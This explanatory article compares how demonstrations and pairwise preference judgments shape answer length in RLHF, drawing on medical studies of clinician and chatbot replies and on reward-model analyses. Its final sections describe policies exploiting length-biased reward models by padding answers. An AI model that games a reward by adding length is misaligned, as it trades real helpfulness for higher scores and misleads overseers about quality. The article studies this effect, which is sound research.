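# Length and Verbosity Gaps Between Demonstration Writers and Preference Raters

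## How do written examples and pairwise judgments each define a good answer?

A language model continues text by assigning a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one, based on the text so far. Developers turn such a model into an assistant by training it on human data about good answers. In the two main forms of this data, people either write answers for the model to imitate or choose between existing answers. The two forms sometimes conflict, including on how long an answer should be.

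Suppose someone asks how to get red wine out of a white cotton shirt. A person hired to write an example answer might write these 40 words: "Blot the stain with a clean cloth; don't rub it. Cover it with salt for ten minutes, rinse with cold water, then soak the shirt in detergent and cool water for half an hour before washing. Check it before drying." A language model might write 150 words that give the same steps, explain that heat from a dryer can fix the stain for good, and add a treatment for a stain that has already dried. Its answer might also open with a remark about how frustrating wine stains are and close by repeating the steps. Training on written examples favours the 40-word answer because the person wrote it, while training on pairwise judgments favours whichever answer people pick when they see both, which is often the longer one.

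### Learning from written answers

A demonstration is an answer that someone writes for a prompt as an example of what the model should produce. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used demonstrations to build InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, assembled demonstrations for roughly 13,000 training prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce them. This step is supervised fine-tuning. Write π for the policy, meaning the language model that produces the answers, x for a prompt and y for its demonstration. Fine-tuning then adjusts π to maximise

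log π(y | x) = Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

summed over all the demonstrations. Each token of the human answer becomes more probable, given the prompt and the tokens before it.

Demonstrations teach a model how long its answers should be through the end marker, a special token the model produces to finish an answer. The model learns to predict this token like any other, so a demonstration that stops after 40 words trains it to stop there too. The training objective is the same whether the writer stopped because the answer was complete or to save effort.

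Under this kind of training, a good answer is one that the demonstrators would probably have written. A demonstration comes without a score or a worse alternative, so the data do not show which departures from it are serious faults and which are harmless paraphrases. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, class supervised fine-tuning as behaviour cloning, the most basic form of imitation learning. Its known weakness is that errors compound. After one wrong token, the model is continuing a text that no demonstrator produced, which makes further errors more likely. The best available upper bound on the expected number of mistakes grows with the square of the number of steps.

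### Learning from choices

A preference rater sees two or more finished answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The InstructGPT contractors also did this, for about 33,000 training prompts. They ranked 4 to 9 answers at a time, and since a ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, each ranking yielded up to 36 comparisons.

A policy cannot imitate a choice directly, so developers first fit a reward model, a model that gives any answer a score. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

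P(A beats B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Suppose the long answer about the wine stain scores 2 and the short one scores 1. The difference is 1 and σ(1) is 0.73, so the model predicts that raters will pick the long answer about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would make it 88 times, and a difference of 0 would make it 50. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices by minimising −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). With the long answer one point ahead, this loss is 0.31 when a rater picks it and 1.31 when a rater picks the short one. Each time a rater picks the lower-scoring answer, training narrows the gap between the two scores.

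A reward model trained on comparisons predicts which of two answers a rater will prefer using only the difference between their scores. Adding 100 to both scores changes no prediction, so Ouyang and colleagues had to choose a zero point, which they did by shifting the scores until the demonstrations averaged 0. Such a model can rank two answers without establishing that either is good. Lambert notes in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the chosen answer in comparison data is likewise often just the best of those available, and all of them may be wrong.

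The judgments are also noisy. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Bradley-Terry treats disagreement as probability, which is convenient but hides opposing preferences. If half the raters love long answers and half hate them, the fitted difference between long and short answers is zero, as it would be if nobody cared about length.

### From a reward to a policy

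With a reward in hand, the obvious next step is to train the policy to earn as much of it as possible. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show why that goes wrong. The best policy would put all its probability on the single highest-scoring answer, and it would do so even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually the model that came out of supervised fine-tuning:

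maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π/π_ref) over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies match, and β sets the strength of the penalty for diverging from π_ref. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, usually means this sequence of fine-tuning, reward modelling and penalised optimisation.

The optimum has a simple form, and the reason is short. At the optimum the quantity r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) must be equal for every answer the policy might give. If it were higher for one answer than for another, moving a little probability towards that answer would raise the objective. Solving for π gives

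π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) only makes the probabilities add up to one. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes the result as the reference policy tilted towards high-reward answers. Korbak and colleagues read it as Bayesian updating, with the reference policy as the prior and the reward as the evidence.

A mild majority preference among raters can become a nearly universal habit in the policy, and this depends as much on β as on the raters. If the reference policy writes the long and short stain answers equally often and the long one scores one point higher, the optimal policy at β = 1 writes the long answer 73% of the time, the same share as the raters who chose it. That rises to 88% at β = 0.5 and above 99.99% at β = 0.1. Actual training runs do not reach this optimum exactly. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized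 RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) points out that practical algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the change than to the final output.

### From answers back to a reward

The formula that turns a reward into a policy can also be used in reverse, to infer a reward from answers that a good policy would produce. This is called inverse reinforcement learning, and it lets demonstrations, like comparisons, be expressed as a reward.

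Many rewards explain the same behaviour. For example, a reward of zero for everything makes any conduct optimal. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) resolves this ambiguity by choosing the distribution over behaviours that matches the demonstrations on average in a set of measured features and is otherwise as random as possible. Under this distribution, the probability of a behaviour is proportional to the exponential of its reward.

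The method was tested on GPS traces from 25 taxi drivers, covering more than 100,000 miles around Pittsburgh. Each route was described by 22 features, such as the miles driven on each type of road and the number of each type of turn. The model was trained on a fifth of the usable trips and then predicted routes for the rest. Its most likely route matched 79% of the distance the drivers actually drove, compared with 72% for a model that assumed they took the fastest route.

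For a language model, the route is an answer and each turn is a token. The same learning rule applies, so the weight on a feature changes by the demonstrators' average for that feature minus the current policy's average. If length is a feature, and people's answers average 40 words while the policy's average 60, the weight on length goes down. It stops changing when the averages match.

Li, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Reward and Policy Jointly from Demonstration and Preference Improves Alignment*, show that when the list of possible answers is fixed, the inferred rewards must reproduce how often each answer appears among the demonstrations. Suppose the list holds only the two stain answers, and 80 writers out of 100 give the short one. With β = 1 and a prior that favors neither answer, those 4-to-1 odds mean the short answer must lead by ln 4, or about 1.39 points. Raters who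 picked the long answer 73 times in 100 implied a one-point lead for it. The two sources therefore favor opposite answers to the same prompt, and a joint reward model fitted to both must be a compromise between them.

That calculation depends partly on the assumption of "no prior tilt". If the reference policy already writes the short answer 80% of the time, a reward of zero reproduces the demonstrations perfectly, and the demonstrations imply no preference for brevity. This is plausible because developers have usually just fine-tuned the reference policy on demonstrations.

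In *Beyond Imitation*, Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) prove that supervised fine-tuning is a special case of inverse reinforcement learning, provided that later tokens count as much as earlier ones and the reward carries no extra regularisation. Under these conditions, a fine-tuned model contains an implicit reward for every token. The logarithm of a probability is never positive, so each further token can only lower an answer's total score or leave it unchanged, which favours short answers. Some of the apparent preference for brevity in demonstrations could therefore be an artefact of the scoring. Li, Vu and colleagues remove this automatic penalty by subtracting the log-probabilities of a checkpoint saved halfway through fine-tuning.

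### Why developers use both

Cost is much of the reason. Sun and van der Schaar describe asking people for ideal answers at scale as prohibitively expensive and mentally demanding, whereas most people can choose the better of two answers. *SuperHF* (2023), which proposes an alternative to the usual RLHF training, likewise notes that good demonstrations often cost more at scale than comparisons. Comparisons are still expensive; Lambert puts a smaller contract for preference data at around $500,000. Preference data also work best when the answers come from a recent version of the model in training, a restriction that does not apply to demonstrations.

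Written examples and pairwise judgments also carry different information. Raters can recognise an answer better than any they could write, so training on comparisons can help a model write better answers than its demonstrators. But comparisons cover only the answers raters are shown. If every candidate runs to 150 words, comparing them can't show that 40 would have been enough. A demonstration shows a whole answer, including material that no candidate contained and where the answer ends.

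Li, Zeng and colleagues train on written examples and pairwise judgments together, using a single weighted objective, and report better results than training in the usual sequence of stages. They scored their smaller models with a separate reward model and their larger ones on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and truthfulness. These are reasonable tests of whether combining the data helps overall, but none isolates the effect of length.

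### Length, detail and verbosity

Length is the number of tokens or words in an answer. Detail is relevant content that a shorter answer leaves out, and verbosity is length that adds no relevant content. For example, a short answer to "At what temperature does water boil?" is "100 °C". The answer "100 °C at sea level, and about 90 °C at 3,000 metres" adds detail. "Great question! As you may know, water boils at exactly 100 °C" is about as long as the detailed answer but adds only verbosity.

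Whether a detail is useful or verbose depends on the reader. The boiling point of water at 3,000 metres helps someone cooking pasta in the Andes but is unnecessary for a child filling in a worksheet. Raters mostly have to guess who the reader is. Ouyang and colleagues acknowledge that their raters had not written the prompts and may have misread what the users wanted.

In the wine stain example, the model's answer is 110 words longer than the person's. If 60 of those words cover the dryer and the dried stain and the other 50 are sympathy and repetition, a rater who picks this answer may want the 60 words and put up with the 50, or may take the length as a sign of care. The recorded choice is the same in both cases. Lambert lists verbosity among the known biases in preference data and considers it easier to detect and mitigate than, for example, flattery of the user. A program can count tokens,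 but deciding whether the extra ones are worth reading requires judging the content, even when raters have instructions. The guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations counted "not giving overly long or rambling answers" as part of being helpful, but left each rater to decide what "overly" meant.

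## Do raters choose longer answers than people write?

Raters often choose longer answers than people write. The best-measured comparisons come from medicine, where researchers have taken questions that clinicians had already answered, had a language model answer them too, and asked people to judge both replies. The clinicians' replies are only stand-ins for demonstrations, because clinicians wrote them to help a patient and get on to the next message, not to give a model an example to learn from. A contractor whose whole job is to write good answers may well write more.

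### Clinicians' replies beside a model's

*Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Generated Responses to Patient Messages* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2024) compared clinicians' replies to 59 patient messages from Stanford's health records with AI replies to the same messages. Two AI systems generated replies, six clinicians rated these for information quality and empathy, and the study used the set that scored best. Thirty volunteers then rated their satisfaction with the AI and clinician replies from 1 to 5, with three people judging each reply. The clinicians' replies averaged 254 characters and scored 3.05 for satisfaction, while the AI replies averaged 1,471 characters and scored 3.96.

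The study's design favours the AI in two ways. The volunteers saw the best of several AI versions, but they saw the clinician's reply as it was sent. They were also not the patients, so a two-line reply that would make sense to someone who saw the doctor last week could seem curt to them.

Kim and colleagues found that longer replies scored higher only among the clinicians' replies, not the AI's, which suggests that people don't simply like length. A clinician's reply one standard deviation longer went with satisfaction 0.23 standard deviations higher, while the figure for the AI replies was 0.10 and could easily have been chance. A natural reading is that extra words help a very short reply and stop helping once it is long enough. The breakdown by specialty fits this reading less neatly, since endocrinologists wrote the longest replies, at 362 characters, and got about the same satisfaction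 as the internists, who averaged 146.

For *Performance of Large Language Models in Patient Complaint Resolution*, Yong, Tung and colleagues (2024) collected 19 complaint emails sent to a Singapore hospital and the replies from its patient relations staff. They asked ChatGPT to answer the same emails in at most 250 words, or 350 for complex cases, because they expected its replies to be long. The staff's replies averaged 76 words and ChatGPT's averaged 238. All 188 respondents, most of them health workers, scored both replies out of 10 without knowing who had written which. ChatGPT's median score was 8 on every scale, while the staff's was 4 for empathy and 5 on the others. For one complaint about access to care, 97% of respondents preferred ChatGPT's reply.

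Each extra word was associated with about 0.017 more quality points. Over a gap of 162 words, that is 2.75 points, nearly the whole difference between 5 and 8. But this slope mixes the effects of length and authorship, because ChatGPT wrote the long replies and the staff wrote almost all the short ones. When Yong and colleagues separated the two in a mediation analysis, they attributed 0.77 points of the quality difference to word count. One 195-word staff reply scored higher than the other staff replies on every scale, but lower than six ChatGPT replies of similar length. A single reply is weak evidence, but it fits the mediation result that length contributed to ChatGPT's lead but did not account for most of it.

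In the published example, a patient had complained about a rude receptionist. Both replies said that someone had counselled her, that managers would monitor her, and that the matter would count in her annual review. ChatGPT's reply was more than twice as long, and it also thanked the patient for praising two other employees, expressed regret at greater length, and gave several assurances about the hospital's standards. Much of this is verbosity by the definitions in the previous section, but a fuller apology may be a large part of what someone who feels badly treated wants from a reply.

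Raters can prefer a longer answer to a shorter one and still find it too long. In *Comparative Analysis of Large Language Model and Physician-Generated Responses*, Vedder, Blank and colleagues (2025) asked patients directly about length. They gathered 200 questions about weight-loss surgery from German patients and had two surgical experts and GPT-4o answer them. Then 189 patients each judged the answers to ten questions without knowing the source, rating length from 1 (far too short) to 5 (far too long), with 3 as ideal. The physicians' answers scored 2.4 and GPT-4o's scored 3.4.

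On average, these patients found the physicians' answers too short and GPT-4o's a little too long. Vedder and colleagues report mean lengths of 262 and 607 characters, but these averages give the 13 hard questions as much weight as the 97 easy ones. Counting every question equally lowers the means to about 228 and 584. If the length rating rises steadily between those two points, the ideal answer had around 440 characters, nearly twice what the physicians wrote and a quarter less than what GPT-4o wrote. This estimate is rough, and the average may hide disagreement among patients, but a model that copied the length of either the physicians' or GPT-4o's answers would still have missed the ideal.

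When the same patients were asked to choose, 64.9% preferred the model's answers, 18.5% preferred the physicians', and the rest had no preference. A reward model trained on these choices could learn that patients tend to prefer the longer answer, but not that they also found it slightly too long.

Patients also rated the model's answers as much more complete, at 4.5 against 3.4, while an independent expert who read the answers blind found the two sources about equally complete. One question shows how this could happen. A patient asked whether it was safe to take the antibiotic cefuroxime after surgery. In English translation, the physician took 30 words to explain that a gastric bypass can reduce drug absorption, but that cefuroxime should still work well enough. The model's answer was longer, at 48 words, but left out absorption. Its advice to check for allergies, follow the instructions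 and watch for side effects would apply to almost any medicine.

### When the shorter answer won

*Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025) compared answers to 70 difficult medication questions that hospital doctors had sent to a drug information centre in Hannover. Physicians at the centre wrote one set of answers and ChatGPT 3.5 generated the other. The median length was 77 words for the physicians' answers and 186 for ChatGPT's. Three evaluators, ranging from a first-year resident to a specialist with 23 years of experience, preferred the physicians' answer in 97% to 100% of cases.

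The reason was accuracy. Depending on the evaluator, between 33% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers contained factual errors, against 6% to 17% of the physicians'. ChatGPT described Actrapid, an insulin, as a painkiller. The model was a free 2023 version answering in German, so its error rate doesn't show how accurate current systems are. The evaluators also co-wrote the study and recognised ChatGPT's answers almost every time, which may have led them to judge those answers more harshly. But bias alone is unlikely to explain such a wide margin.

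Krichevsky and colleagues compared their answer lengths with those in an earlier study by Ayers and colleagues, in which physicians had answered members of the public on a social media forum. The median answer in that study was 52 words for the physicians and 211 for ChatGPT, and the evaluators rated ChatGPT's answers higher for both quality and empathy. The two studies had similar gaps in length but opposite results. They differed in who was asking, how hard the questions were, and how much work had gone into the short answers. The Hannover answers were short, at 77 words, because the physicians had selected what mattered. A team drafted each answer and a senior physician approved it, a process that typically took between half an hour and two hours by the researchers' estimate.

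*Ability of ChatGPT to Replace Doctors in Patient Education* (Yan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) likewise used polished human answers, taken from a popular Chinese question-and-answer book on inflammatory bowel disease. Eight specialists edited the book, and 55 practitioners and five experienced patients contributed to it. Three doctors and three patients compared its answers to 263 questions with answers from ChatGPT 3.5. They chose ChatGPT in 48.4% of 1,578 judgments, which is statistically indistinguishable from an even split. They rated ChatGPT's answers as more complete, at 4.21 against 3.88 out of 5, but their ratings of overall quality were almost identical. For 20 questions that patients had helped to answer, the book's answers were clearly better than ChatGPT's.

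Yan and colleagues compared completeness rather than word counts, so their result is only indirect evidence about length. It shows that raters can notice that an answer covers more and still not prefer it. Together with the Hannover result, it also suggests that raters in other studies preferred long AI answers partly because the human answers were hurried.

### What else changes along with length

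None of these studies varied length alone. The longer answers also differed in author, tone and content, and any of these differences could explain the raters' choices.

Tone is the best documented of these factors. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* replicated the result of Ayers and colleagues with a large online sample and coded what the replies contained. The chatbot's replies had more validation, more praise for seeking help, and more medical and emotional information. They were also more clearly structured and seemed less hurried. Most of these features make a reply longer, so a rater who responds to them will tend to pick the longer reply even without caring about length.

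Participants also gave higher empathy ratings to replies they thought a physician had written, regardless of who wrote them. The highest ratings went to chatbot replies that the researchers had attributed to a physician. A study that doesn't hide the author may therefore understate how much people like the longer text.

Length can also make an answer worse. In *Comparison of Emotional Content in Text Responses From Physicians and AI Chatbots*, Burns, Bice and colleagues (2026) put 100 questions from a telehealth website to ChatGPT and Gemini in May 2025. The physicians' answers on the site averaged 194 words, compared with 477 for ChatGPT and 889 for Gemini. Gemini's answers were also the hardest to read by standard readability formulas, at about an American eleventh-grade level, compared with about ninth grade for the physicians' answers. Burns and colleagues did not ask anyone to choose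 between the answers, so it is unclear whether raters would still have favoured the longer one at nearly 900 words.

### How long are real demonstrations?

Raters have also judged answers from people who were writing to train a model. *WebGPT* (2021) describes an OpenAI system that searches the web before answering a question. Contractors wrote demonstrations with the same browsing tool, and raters then compared the best model's answers with demonstrators' answers. The raters preferred the model's answers 56% of the time, counting ties as half.

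This 56% preference is a far smaller margin than in the complaint study or the bariatric one, even though the model wrote 64 answers to each question and a reward model picked the best. But the demonstrators also had better conditions for writing than most clinicians. Their instructions stressed much the same qualities as the raters' instructions, they had references to work from, and they spent about 15 minutes on each answer. Raters judged whole answers, so the 56% does not isolate the effect of length. It does suggest that the large preferences in medicine are a poor guide to how raters would judge carefully written demonstrations.

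Demonstration lengths vary widely between datasets. Ouyang and colleagues report in an appendix that demonstrations in InstructGPT's training data averaged 38 tokens (median 18) for prompts that contractors had made up and 88 tokens (median 39) for prompts from real customers. The same contractors wrote both sets of demonstrations, so the difference probably reflects the prompts.

Many prompts needed no more than an 18-token demonstration. InstructGPT's tasks included labelling the sentiment of a tweet and extracting keywords from a text. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) gives two examples from the same source dataset in FLAN, a large collection of language tasks. One prompt asks for a positive Yelp review, and the answer is a full review. The other supplies a long review and asks for its sentiment, and the whole answer is "positive".

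This makes it risky to compare the average demonstration with the average answer in a preference dataset. InstructGPT's demonstrations and comparisons came largely from different prompts. Contractors wrote 89% of the training prompts for demonstrations, whereas customers supplied 80% of those for comparisons. Even if raters had no preference for longer answers, the answers they chose would probably have been longer than the demonstrations.

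*How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) measured a dozen public datasets the same way, and *RefGPT* (2023) gives separate counts for some of them. The table shows both sets of figures beside InstructGPT's. Where two counts exist, they differ by up to a third, partly because *RefGPT* includes only the English portions.

| Dataset | Who wrote the answers | Mean answer length in tokens | Counted by |
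|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, contractors' prompts | Contractors | 38 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| InstructGPT, customers' prompts | Contractors | 88 | Ouyang and colleagues |
| Dolly | People | 78–91 | *RefGPT*; Wang and colleagues |
| Open Assistant | People | 170–213 | *RefGPT*; Wang and colleagues |
| Alpaca | An early OpenAI model, Davinci-003 | 65 | Wang and colleagues |
| GPT4-Alpaca | GPT-4 | 162 | Wang and colleagues |
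| UltraChat (questions about the world) | A language model | 208 | *RefGPT* |
| ShareGPT | Various models, in users' shared chats | 269–358 | *RefGPT*; Wang and colleagues |

People sometimes write long demonstrations. Dolly and Open Assistant are both crowdsourced, but answers in Open Assistant are more than twice as long as those in Dolly, and longer than GPT-4's answers to the Alpaca prompts.

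Chatbot Arena is a useful benchmark for the length of answers that raters see. Visitors to the website put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. *From Real to Synthetic* (2025) counts 224 tokens per turn in a release of 33,000 Arena conversations, compared with 211 in Open Assistant and 174 in Dolly. The counts seem to include the user's prompt, because Dolly's is about twice its answer length in the table. By these counts, the gap between human demonstrations and the answers that raters see is small for Open Assistant and moderate for Dolly. Because the Arena figure averages winning and losing answers together, it doesn't show how often the longer of two answers wins.

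Models trained on longer demonstrations also tend to do better in comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained the same 13-billion-parameter model on each dataset and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of Davinci-003. The version trained on Dolly won 14% of the time and the version trained on Open Assistant 58%, close to the 63% for GPT4-Alpaca. Across all their models, the win rate rose strongly with the number of different tokens in the answers. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, so human authorship evidently doesn't explain the Dolly version's low win rate. However, the datasets differ in more than length, and GPT-4's judgments may not match people's.

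### Why writers stop early

Each additional sentence takes a writer time and effort, while a rater only has to read it. In the bariatric study, physicians spent an average of 71 seconds per answer, weighting every question equally. At that pace, matching the length of GPT-4o's answers would have taken them nearly two more minutes per question, or about six hours over all 200. GPT-4o produced each answer in under three seconds, and a patient can read the extra text in perhaps 15. A physician could therefore reasonably decide not to write additional sentences, even while thinking them worth having.

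Doctors usually have little time to answer messages. In *Physician Response Time When Communicating With Patients Over the Internet*, 14 physicians answered 1,113 questions and spent an average of 2.3 minutes on each. Only 1.5% of the answers took more than ten minutes, whereas WebGPT's demonstrators needed 15 minutes for a typical answer.

If the effort of writing keeps replies short, replies should get longer when a draft already exists. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* (Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues, 2024) followed 122 physicians at the University of California San Diego as it began to put AI drafts in doctors' inboxes. Of these physicians, 52 had volunteered to receive drafts, and the study randomised when each volunteer's drafts began. The volunteers' replies became 17.9% longer once drafts were available. The time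 they spent writing did not change measurably, but they spent about a fifth longer reading before they started writing.

The doctors may have wanted to say more all along, or they may have left in text that they would never have typed because cutting it also takes effort. In the published examples, doctors edited the drafts substantially. One cut a draft from 103 words to 59 and kept only its first sentence, while another kept the pleasantries of a 160-word draft, changed much of the substance, and ended up with 173 words. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, also found that the drafts were generally longer than clinicians' own messages and that clinicians nearly always edited them before sending.

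Pay can strengthen a writer's incentive to keep answers short. A writer who earns a fixed sum per answer gets nothing for an extra sentence, while one on an hourly rate is paid for the time it takes. WebGPT's contractors were paid by the hour, which may be one reason their answers compared well with the model's. But pay cannot fully explain how much people write. Cohen, Elhadad and Birk (2013), in *Analysis of Free Online Physician Advice Services*, found that physicians' answers averaged 109 words on the American site WebMD and 35 on the Israeli site BeOK. Both medical advice sites relied mainly on unpaid volunteers. Hebrew needs fewer words than English to say the same thing, but even after a correction for that, BeOK's answers would average only about 50 words in English.

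The two websites had different conventions. On BeOK, physicians worked through every question in a forum, and three of them together answered more than 6,000 in one year. On WebMD, they joined discussions among patients and could choose the questions that interested them. Physicians on both sites mostly used short answers to tell one patient what to do and long ones to explain a condition in general terms. Those on each site, and in each specialty within it, could develop their own idea of an answer's purpose.

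Answer length also depends on the writer's habits. Among WebMD's regular contributors, the average answer ranged from 60 words for one physician to 160 for another. On BeOK, two ear, nose and throat specialists averaged about 18 and 62 words. Question length correlated only weakly with answer length, with correlations between 0.17 and 0.29. When a few people write much of a training set, their habits can affect the answer length a model learns. The five busiest of WebGPT's 56 contractors provided about half of its data.

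Instructions can override all of this. In *Evaluation of artificial intelligence (AI) chatbots for providing sexual health information*, nurses wrote their answers as summary notes, with a median length of 25 words. Three chatbots that answered the same questions had medians between 83 and 137. The note format made the nurses' answers short, but they were still right 98.5% of the time. Instructions to raters can also favor longer answers. WebGPT's guidelines ranked additional helpful information, even if it did not answer the question directly, above the amount of irrelevant information. A rater who follows that ranking will often have good reason to pick the fuller answer.

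The length of a demonstration is therefore partly a record of the conditions in which someone wrote it.

### What synthetic demonstrations change

A language model can also write demonstrations, and adding a sentence takes it almost no effort. The clearest evidence of how this affects length comes from Alpaca and GPT4-Alpaca, which use the same 52,002 instructions. Wang and colleagues report that Davinci-003's answers averaged 65 tokens and GPT-4's averaged 162. Because the instructions are the same, the mix of tasks cannot explain why the answers became two and a half times as long.

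The Alpaca figures also show that synthetic demonstrations can be short. At 65 tokens, Davinci-003's answers are shorter than the ones people wrote for Dolly, and some earlier synthetic datasets average under 30 tokens. Length depends heavily on which model writes the answers and what the prompts ask for.

Most later datasets are much longer. *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations* (2023) introduced UltraChat, a set of about 1.5 million synthetic conversations that averages 309 tokens per message. *From Real to Synthetic* counts tokens per turn and reports 364 for UltraChat and 475 for Evol Instruct, whose instructions a model had rewritten to be more complex. SynthQuestions, the million-example dataset the paper introduces, has 802, while Chatbot Arena has 224. The gap has reversed for these datasets, with demonstrations longer than the answers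 that human raters compared.

Differences in the prompts partly explain the reversal. SynthQuestions uses deliberately complicated instructions, which are longer and need longer answers, while Arena visitors often ask simple things. The Arena conversations also come from older models, and chatbots have since become wordier. On the telehealth questions that Burns and colleagues used, ChatGPT's answers were about two and a half times as long as the physicians', and Gemini's were more than four times as long. A preference dataset collected from such models would contain much longer answers than the early Arena data.

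Synthetic demonstrations also probably reflect some of the raters' tastes, because developers had trained models such as GPT-4 on human preferences before anyone used them to write demonstrations. A developer who combines these demonstrations with preference comparisons may count the same preference for length twice.

Demonstrations push a reward model towards shorter answers only if they are shorter than the answers of the policy being trained. Under the inverse reinforcement learning rule described earlier, if a policy averages 200 tokens on a set of prompts, 90-token demonstrations for the same prompts would lower the reward for length, and 350-token demonstrations would raise it. In the second case, if raters also favour the longer answer, both kinds of human data would push the reward model towards longer answers.

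## How strongly do reward models trained on comparisons favour length?

In some preference datasets, the longer answer wins only slightly more than half the comparisons, yet the reward models trained on such data in 2023 scored answers largely by length. Newer reward models seem to depend less on length, and some score padded answers to school mathematics problems too low.

### From the data to the reward

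Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained reward models on three preference datasets and measured how closely the scores followed length. The WebGPT comparisons come from hired raters. The Stack comparisons come from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, where the answer with more upvotes counts as better. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers in each pair and nobody compared them. The "worse" answer is the one written from a prompt that asked, for example, for unhelpful output. Only the WebGPT figures therefore reflect the choices of preference raters.

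| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of the labels | Hired raters | Upvotes | A prompted model |
| Longer-wins rate | 55.7% | 59.6% | 63.1% |
| Reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs | 61.5% | 70% | 80% |
| Correlation between reward and length | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Policy's mean answer length before and after training, in tokens | 100, 230 | 203, 257 | 59, 94 |
| Share of the reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |

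The longer-wins rate is the share of comparisons in which the longer answer wins, so a dataset that doesn't favour either length would be at 50%. Some preference datasets favour longer answers only slightly. In the one that *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) analyses, chosen answers average 956 characters and rejected ones 940. Stack's higher rate may partly reflect effort. Longer Stack Exchange replies tend to get more upvotes, and *WorldPM* (2025) suggests that their writers have usually put more work into them.

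Singhal and colleagues took eight generated answers to each prompt and measured the correlation between reward model score and length within each set, so differences between prompts did not affect the result. A correlation of 0 would mean no linear relation between score and length, and 1 would mean that every extra token raised the score by the same amount. The correlation averaged 0.72 for the WebGPT model.

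The longer-wins rate (55.7%) and the correlation between score and length (0.72) are on different scales, so they can't be compared directly. In the Bradley-Terry model, a 55.7% chance of winning corresponds to a score difference of ln(0.557/0.443), or only about 0.23 points. The correlation measures how consistently scores follow length, regardless of how many points length is worth. A reward model that gave the same tiny bonus for each token and had learned nothing else would have a correlation of 1. A slight preference for longer responses in the data can therefore dominate the scores if the model learns little else from the comparisons.

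The WebGPT reward model predicted the raters' choices only six percentage points better than a rule of always picking the longer answer. The RLCD model beat that rule by 17 points, so it had clearly learned more than length, but its scores still followed length almost as closely as the WebGPT model's did.

Not all reward models favour length. When Singhal and colleagues trained one on judgments of harmlessness, the correlation between length and reward was about −0.3, which makes sense because refusals are short and harmless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that summaries became too long when they tuned a model for summary quality and too short when they tuned it for factual accuracy. But *Loose lips sink ships* (2023) reports a strong positive correlation outside these three datasets, in a reward model trained on helpfulness and harmlessness data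 together.

### From the reward to the policy

Singhal and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward using proximal policy optimisation (a standard reinforcement learning algorithm) with a KL penalty. Answers grew longer on all three datasets and more than doubled in length on WebGPT.

To measure how much of the gain came from length, they sorted answers from before and after training into buckets 20 tokens wide. Answers in a bucket are about equally long, so if the trained policy's answers score higher there, something other than length must have improved. They averaged these within-bucket gains, giving more weight to buckets with more answers, and divided the result by the total gain. On WebGPT, the average within-bucket gain was 0.02 points and the total gain was 0.82, so only about 2% of the improvement was independent of length.

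The other 0.80 points came with 130 extra tokens, so the length coefficient θ, the reward for each added token, is roughly 0.006, or 0.6 points per 100 tokens. The reward model predicts that a longer answer with a 0.6-point lead will win about 65% of the time.

The 2% figure is unreliable because the WebGPT answers grew so much that few buckets held answers from both before and after training. With a KL penalty three times as strong, the two sets overlapped more and the share was 15%. Stack's share of 53% may be too high because its answers were already close to the maximum length before training, so the policy had little room to gain from writing more.

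The method also attributes to length the effect of anything that changes along with it. For example, one quiz question in the WebGPT data asks which mixture a strong magnet would separate. Before training, the policy answered "paper cups and plastic cups". Afterwards, it correctly chose the iron and aluminium nails and added over a hundred words about magnets and the other options. The two answers fall into different length buckets, so the method counts any reward for fixing the mistake as a gain from length.

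To see how much the learned reward was contributing, Singhal and colleagues replaced it with a formula that depends only on length:

r(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

The formula gives its highest score, 1, to an answer of the target length L, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. On WebGPT, the policy trained on the formula won 56% of comparisons with the policy that training started from, and the one trained on the learned reward won 58%. On the other datasets, the formula did slightly better than the learned reward, with 59% against 58% on Stack and 64% against 63% on RLCD.

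The judges of these answers were 12 simulated "annotators", made up of OpenAI models with different prompts, which may themselves favour length. But such a bias can't explain the whole result. When Singhal and colleagues sampled eight answers from the starting policy and kept the longest, the kept answers averaged 141 tokens on WebGPT and won only 48% of the time. The policy trained on the formula won 56% of the time with answers that averaged 118 tokens, so training for length must have also changed other features of the answers.

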